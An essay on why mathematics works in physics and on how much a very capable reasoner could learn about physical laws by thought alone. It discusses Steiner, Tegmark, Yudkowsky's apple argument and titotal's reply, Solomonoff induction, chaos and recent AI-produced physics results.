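If selection explains most of mathematics' success in physics, more mathematics would mainly extend the range of cases that physicists can handle, and returns would fall as the easy cases ran out. *How not to factor a miracle* (2015) offers a more hopeful version of this explanation, attributing the success of physics to breaking problems into parts and solving them separately. That method may be reaching its limits, and if so, new mathematics is the best hope of going beyond it.

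### Human taste as a guide

The philosopher Mark Steiner used Wigner's puzzle to argue that human beings have a special place in the universe. Steiner thinks physicists in the early twentieth century had to guess the laws governing atoms, because they couldn't observe atoms directly or derive the laws from older physics. They based their guesses on mathematical analogies with earlier theories, and sometimes only on similarities in notation. Steiner also claims that mathematicians choose concepts by standards of beauty peculiar to our species. If he is right, the success of these guesses suggests that the universe is suited to human minds.

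The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Applicability of Mathematics* reports Peter Simons's reply that physicists may have been desperate enough to try anything. To judge how well mathematical analogies work, we would also need to count the failures, which may be more common than Wigner suggests. Johannes Kepler tried to explain the spacing of the planets by fitting the five regular solids inside one another, and in 1867 Lord Kelvin proposed that atoms were knotted rings in the ether. Both ideas used beautiful mathematics but were wrong. In a single paper in 1931, Paul Dirac predicted the positron, which Carl Anderson found the next year, and showed that quantum theory allows isolated magnetic poles, which nobody has found.

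Mathematical taste may also be less specific to humans than Steiner thinks, because any reasoner with limited memory would benefit from concepts that cover many cases.

If Steiner is right, a machine looking for new laws should stay close to human mathematics, and concepts it developed to suit very different tastes would mostly be useless in physics. The isolated artificial communities that Hadari and Koberda propose could test this. If communities with tastes unlike ours produced concepts just as useful to physicists, Steiner would probably be wrong.

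### A world made of mathematics

The physicist Max Tegmark offers the boldest explanation. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), he argues that the physical world is a mathematical structure, meaning a set of abstract things with relations between them. The names of the things don't matter. For example, adding 0s and 1s by the rule 1 + 1 = 0 has the same structure as adding even and odd numbers.

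Tegmark assumes that a physical reality exists independently of us. He argues that a complete description of it should make sense to aliens or computers that share none of our concepts, so it can't rely on words like "particle" that get their meaning from human experience. Without such words, the description contains only abstract things and their relations, so it describes a mathematical structure. Tegmark adds that if two structures match exactly, they are the same structure, and concludes that the physical world is this mathematical structure.

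The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield objects in *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) that the argument establishes only that the world has a mathematical structure. This seems right, because things with the same structure can differ in other ways. A wooden chess set and a chess program can share the structure of the game, even though the set is flammable and the program isn't.

Even if the world is a mathematical structure, that doesn't explain why we can understand it. The bits of Chaitin's Omega are mathematically defined, but no short theory generates them. A universe whose events followed those bits would also be a mathematical structure, but its physicists could not find simple laws that describe it. Tegmark suggests that only computable and decidable structures exist, which may help to explain why our laws appear simple. But a computable structure can still have very long rules.

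Tegmark predicts that physicists will find more mathematical regularities in nature, as they did after Wigner's essay, when they developed the standard model of particle physics. But anyone who thinks physics is unfinished would predict this too, so finding more regularities is only weak evidence for Tegmark. His explanation is the most encouraging one for a very capable reasoner, because the laws of our world would be among the structures it could study, though it would still have to work out which structure is ours.

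### More laws, better tools or unused theory

Whichever explanation is right, most new mathematics will probably have no use in physics. Wigner accepted that physics uses only a fraction of mathematical concepts, and *Mathemagical 2014* (2015) says mathematicians supply far more mathematics than physics demands. The unused share is hard to measure because a use can come very late. Kepler relied on a book by Apollonius about ellipses and similar curves that was about 1,800 years old. But if mathematics is endless and the fundamental laws are few and short, the share of mathematics that appears in those laws must shrink towards zero.

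The demand for tools is less likely to run out, because simple laws can have endlessly difficult consequences. For example, we could build the six-state machine Antihydra from ordinary parts and understand the physics of each one, but nobody has proved whether the machine would ever halt with an unlimited tape. The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 was progress in working out such consequences, since it settled a question about equations physicists had used since the nineteenth century.

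It's harder to say whether more mathematics would lead to new laws. String theory uses a lot of advanced topology, but no experiment has confirmed it. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. In July 2026 they listed examples by AI of the first two, but put a question mark under frameworks. They think the most important skill AI still lacks is asking the right questions, and the mathematical results of the following months mostly didn't test that skill.

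Quantum theory and general relativity use different mathematical concepts, and physicists had not managed to unite them when Wigner wrote. He also considered whether greater intelligence would help, in a passage he says he wrote "after a great deal of hesitation". He proposed treating intelligence as a continuous variable. If slightly less capable beings would have ended up with theories that contradict each other, then our theories may contradict each other too, because a small gain in ability is unlikely to make an inconsistent picture of the world consistent. We can infer little from this argument about a reasoner far more capable than we are, because it depends on the gain being small. Physicists still have no confirmed theory that unites quantum theory and general relativity, and they can't tell whether they lack the right mathematics or the right measurements.

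## What a very capable reasoner could learn about the physical world by thought

A reasoner that can't make new measurements can still learn more from old ones, and Yudkowsky thinks people have barely begun to do this. In *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He adds that it might guess the theory from a single frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

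Yudkowsky supports this with a story about a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker, sending Earth one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. They get ten years to study it before the next picture arrives. The third picture forces a major revision of their physics, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Yudkowsky concludes that people could work out the physics of a strange world from a few pictures if they had ten years for each, and that a mind that thought fast enough could do the same in seconds.

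The story isn't evidence, because its author decides what the physicists find. Its characters also begin with all the mathematics and physics of an advanced civilization.

### Other laws that fit the same frames

In a 2023 reply to the claim about the apple, a computational physicist who writes as titotal accepts that a superintelligence would learn a lot from the first frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its middle move more than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame makes it possible to estimate acceleration.

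But three frames can't show that the acceleration is constant. Three heights are just enough to calculate the apple's starting height, speed and acceleration, so some constant acceleration will fit them however the apple is moving. The fourth frame provides the first test, of whether the distance the apple falls between frames keeps growing by the same amount, about 1.1 centimetres at 30 frames a second. After that each frame adds less, and titotal asks what someone who had seen the first 2,000 frames could learn from frame 2,001.

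Even a long video would be consistent with many laws. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with distance from the centre of the Earth, but over a one-metre fall it changes by only about three parts in ten million. A webcam can't detect that, so an inverse-square law, an inverse-cube law and a constant force all fit the video. titotal adds that the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or that objects might speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, which makes it look like one of the less plausible options.

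Filming two apples wouldn't reveal the gravitational attraction between them. If they weigh 100 grams each and hang half a metre apart in empty space, gravity moves each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times as hard. To measure this kind of attraction in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment with huge weights and shield it from moving air.

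General relativity would be even harder to infer, because once both theories have been fitted to the apple's acceleration, their predictions for a one-metre fall differ by less than the width of a proton. titotal also admits to a trick with the article's pictures of an apple and some grass, which are computer graphics made with software that includes neither theory of gravity.

Yudkowsky said only that the reasoner would be considering relativity, perhaps ranked well below Newton's theory. One of titotal's alternatives helps Yudkowsky's case, because Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. A brilliant reasoner might well think of curved spacetime while watching an apple. But it would have no good reason to think the idea was likely to be true, though titotal takes Yudkowsky to be claiming that it would.

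### How many bits a law costs

Information theory sets a minimum on the evidence a reasoner needs to identify a physical law. Suppose N candidate laws are equally likely at the start. Each bit of data has two possible values, so n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ laws. Picking out one law therefore takes at least log₂ N bits, which is about 10 bits for a thousand laws, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion.

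Yudkowsky puts the limit another way, which is that a new bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose laws with a total probability of p predict that the next bit is 1, and the others predict 0. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates the other laws, whose share is 1 − p. A 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates a share of p. The expected share eliminated is

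p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest when p is 1/2, where it equals 1/2. When p is 0.99 it is only about 0.02, which is why frame 2,001 is worth so little.

These limits are generous, since the first picture in Yudkowsky's story contains enough bits, in principle, to pick one law out of 10 to the power of 1.26 million. But a bit helps only if the remaining laws predict different values for it. Suppose rival theories predict different extra turns in Mercury's orbit, from 0 to 127 arcseconds per century in whole numbers. Measuring 43 then supplies only seven bits, but they are evidence against Newton's theory, which a thousand hours of watching apples fall wouldn't provide.

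### The ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described an ideal way to learn from data. It starts with every program that could be generating the data and gives each one a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so short programs count for much more than long ones. As data arrive, programs that predicted them badly lose weight. The method predicts the next bit by combining the programs' predictions according to their current weights.

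Solomonoff later proved a remarkable limit on this predictor's mistakes. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the true law. At each step, take the difference between the probability the predictor gives to a 1 and the probability the true law gives, and square it. Then

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 K

The true law starts with a weight of at least 2^(−K), so the predictor always gives the data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true law gives them. The natural logarithm of the true law's probability divided by the predictor's therefore never exceeds K × ln 2. A prediction that is off by e adds at least 2e² to this logarithm on average, so the squared errors add up to at most half of K × ln 2 on average.

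If the program for the true law is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most 347. Giving a 50% chance to something that is certain adds 0.25 to the total, so the predictor can be that wrong only about 1,390 times on average. Or it can be off by 0.1 about 34,700 times, which is less than 1% of the number of bits in one picture from the story. The limit stays the same no matter how much data there is, so in principle the predictor needs very little data to learn a simple law.

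This supports Yudkowsky's claim less than it seems to. The program has to generate the video, so it must describe the camera, the light and the apple as well as the law of gravity. If the law takes 1,000 bits and the scene takes a million, the limit rises to about 347,000, almost all of it because of the scene.

Solomonoff's theorem also limits mistakes about the data but not about the law. If Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same pixels, the predictor can get every pixel right without learning which theory is true. If the program for relativity is 100 bits longer than the program for Newton's theory, its initial weight is about 10³⁰ times smaller, and more video of apples doesn't change that ratio.

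No computer can run the ideal predictor. It would need to determine which programs will eventually print the next bit and which will run forever without doing so, and Turing showed that no program can do this in every case. Just listing the programs of up to 1,000 bits would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps, far beyond Lloyd's limit for the universe. Solomonoff's method therefore needs less data but an impossible amount of computation. A real reasoner has to approximate this method, and a more capable one can find good laws with less searching. Yudkowsky is surely right that people are nowhere near the theoretical limit, but nobody knows how close a physical machine could get.

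### What Einstein already knew

Einstein is a better test of Yudkowsky's view than the apple, because he found a law with little direct evidence for it. *Einstein's Speed* (Yudkowsky, 2008) suggests that he studied the other laws of physics and worked out what a new one should look like. Special relativity had removed absolute speed from physics, and Einstein wanted to treat acceleration similarly. He also knew that an object's resistance to being pushed always matches its weight. He looked for the simplest theory with the right properties.

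On this account, Einstein had plenty of data in the laws that others had spent centuries establishing. A superintelligence that knew those laws would be in a much stronger position than one that had only seen an apple.

Yudkowsky originally wrote that Einstein made no mistakes that experiments had to correct. A reader pointed out that Einstein had spent 1913 to 1915 on a wrong version of general relativity, and gave it up partly because its prediction for Mercury was too small by a factor of two. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Another reader noted that Einstein's first prediction for how far the sun bends starlight was also wrong, and that he was lucky no expedition managed to test it before he fixed it.

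Yudkowsky himself warns that history remembers whoever reached the right answer first, which makes reasoning from scanty evidence look more reliable than it is.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws a different lesson from the same case. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too few observations to generalise from, so he must have made a creative jump to new axioms, and that language models are structurally unable to make such a jump. But if Einstein was generalising from other laws, as Yudkowsky says, the jump is less mysterious, and it is easier to see why it led to a true theory.

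Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity. The Chinese news article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes early attempts of this kind. A model trained on texts from before 1900 suggested that light might break up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, even when its creator gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. In another test, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, and it produced a different wrong law of gravity for each. Solomonoff's predictor would have favoured a single law, since one law takes fewer bits to state than several. These are failures of particular models, some of them trained on little text, so they are weak evidence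 about what a far more capable system could do.

### What someone has to measure

Some facts about the world don't follow from any known law of physics. The standard model of particle physics contains around two dozen constants, such as particle masses, that physicists have had to measure. Arthur Eddington tried to derive one of them by pure thought. He argued that a number now measured at about 137.036 had to be exactly 136. When measurements disagreed, he argued that it had to be exactly 137.

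The physical constants contain little information. Each decimal digit holds about 3.3 bits, so 25 constants to twelve digits each would take about 1,000 bits, about as much as a text message. But a reasoner can't deduce those bits unless a deeper theory fixes them, and then it would need evidence for that theory.

Someone also has to observe the initial conditions, such as how many moons circle a distant planet.

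Thought also cannot replace measurements at energies that nobody has reached. Physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become strong at about a million billion times the energy of collisions in the Large Hadron Collider. Two theories can disagree completely at that energy and still give almost the same predictions at the collider's. In many theories the difference shrinks with the square of the energy ratio, so here it would be about one part in 10³⁰. A clever reasoner might find an overlooked phenomenon that magnifies the difference, as people have sometimes done, but someone would still have to observe it.

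### Forecasts that run out

Even a reasoner that knows the laws of physics exactly can't always predict what will happen, because in a chaotic system, small errors in measuring its current state grow exponentially.

Suppose someone multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten, drops the whole part, and repeats. Starting from 0.582914, this gives 0.82914, then 0.2914, and so on. The rule is simple, but each step uses up one digit, so someone who has measured the starting number to six digits can forecast only six steps. Measuring it ten times as precisely adds one digit, and so one more step.

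The solar system behaves in a similar way over very long periods. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. If δ is the error in the Earth's position today and L is the Earth's distance from the sun, a forecast becomes useless after about

T = 10 million years × log₁₀(L / δ)

| Error in the Earth's position today | Length of useful forecast |
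|---|---|
| 15 metres | 100 million years |
| 1.5 metres | 110 million years |
| 15 centimetres | 120 million years |
| Width of an atom | 210 million years |

Every tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by ten million years. Going from 15 metres to the width of an atom, an improvement of a hundred billion times, only about doubles the forecast, which still falls far short of the several billion years the sun has left to shine.

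Ability does help with other kinds of prediction about chaotic systems. A reasoner can work out how often an event will happen without knowing when, as climate scientists do for heatwaves. It can also keep measuring and making small corrections, as engineers do to keep a spacecraft on course where its path is chaotic.

### Irreducible error and cloud laws

On Noahpinion, Smith quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI as an election forecaster. Their doubts rest on what they call "irreducible error", the mistakes no forecaster can avoid because chance affects the event itself.

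A small calculation shows what they have in mind. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything anyone could know today. If p is this true probability and q is the forecast, the expected squared error of the forecast is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% has an expected squared error of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster, who says 70%, still has an expected squared error of 0.21. Better judgment can remove only the 0.01 that comes from misjudging the probability, and Solomonoff's theorem limits only this part of the error.

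But how much error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster knows. If new data lets a reasoner correctly put the chance at 95%, the first term falls to about 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about people and machines that read the same polls but wrong about a machine that also gathers far more information. Smith himself says that AI got much better at forecasting over the past year.

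Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, describes intelligence as filling in the space between known facts. This works extremely well in mathematics and programming. But most of the universe consists of complex systems, where Sosin says a smarter reasoner "doesn't produce new facts". This is true of a reasoner that only thinks, but one that can choose experiments or design instruments can help us learn new facts faster, and a well-chosen experiment can save years.

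Smith is more optimistic. He thinks there may be many "cloud laws", regularities that are too complicated for a person to understand but not too chaotic to use. His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication and made little progress. Language models then learned to write like people, even though nobody could state the rules. Smith suggests that plasmas, turbulent air and economies might work the same way. Discovering such laws would depend less on being cleverer than a human and more on holding enormous amounts of data in memory at once.

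In Solomonoff's terms, a cloud law has a large K, the length of its shortest program. If K is a billion bits, the limit on total squared error is about 347 million, so a learner may need a huge amount of data before its predictions become good. Language models had that much data because people have written trillions of words. Turbulence is also promising, because engineers can simulate and measure it as often as they like. Economies are harder, because there are only a couple of hundred countries and their histories are short.

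### New theoretical physics from AI

AI systems began to produce new theoretical physics in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, can interact under specific conditions in a way that many physicists had expected to be impossible. GPT-5.2 proposed the formula showing this, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), the proof took 12 hours of computing, and the physicists then spent a week checking it by hand and writing the paper. Three weeks after announcing the gluon result, OpenAI published *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), which reports a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles that would carry gravity.

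In the summer, the physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to do a calculation in his old field that he expected to be out of reach because it required so much computation. Claude did it about a month later, as he describes in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) announced results on two questions connected with quantum gravity. One concerns the temperature at which a black hole becomes more stable than hot gas in a simplified model universe.

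AI has also become very good at routine research calculations. The physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems that would each take a leading expert about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90% of them. When the researchers showed it the official solutions, it found subtle errors in several. It had in fact solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3 per correct answer. Raju does not plan a harder version, because he thinks AI can now do well-defined calculations as hard as any that people can do.

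All of these results work out what existing theories imply. Von Hippel's calculation even concerns a theory that doesn't describe our world. Physicists study it because it is simpler than the theories that do. Such work is close to pure mathematics, and AI has succeeded at both for much the same reasons.

Finding the right new theory is harder. On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, posted an 83-page paper, developed with GPT-6 Astra, that aims to unite general relativity with quantum mechanics (Chundawat, 2026, *Stanford Researcher Proposes Quantum Gravity Framework Using AI*). The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, who works on a rival approach, replied the next day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim, 2026). He had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to theories of this type and check the paper against them. The agents found 21 obstacles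 and judged that the paper solves one, avoids seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim hadn't checked every detail, but knew the subject well enough to be confident that the paper doesn't establish its main claims. He adds that there will be more false alarms, because physics has nothing like Lean.

### More theories than tests

A version of Lean for physics would catch mathematical errors, but it couldn't distinguish a true theory from a consistent false one. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Farmer, 2026) notes that physicists already have several sophisticated candidates for a theory of quantum gravity but lack experimental evidence that favours one of them.

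Greater ability could even make this shortage worse. If physicists know of a thousand theories that fit the existing data equally well, they need at least ten bits of new evidence to choose one. If a more capable reasoner finds a million, they need at least twenty. The reasoner would also help by proving that some candidates are inconsistent or by finding cheap experiments that separate the rest. But once it has done all it can with the existing data, further gains in ability won't reveal which theory is true until someone makes a new measurement.

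Pure mathematicians don't have to wait like this. A proof settles a question as soon as someone has checked it, and other people and programs can use the theorem the same day. New axioms are the closest equivalent in mathematics to new measurements, and the Riemann hypothesis turned out not to require new axioms.
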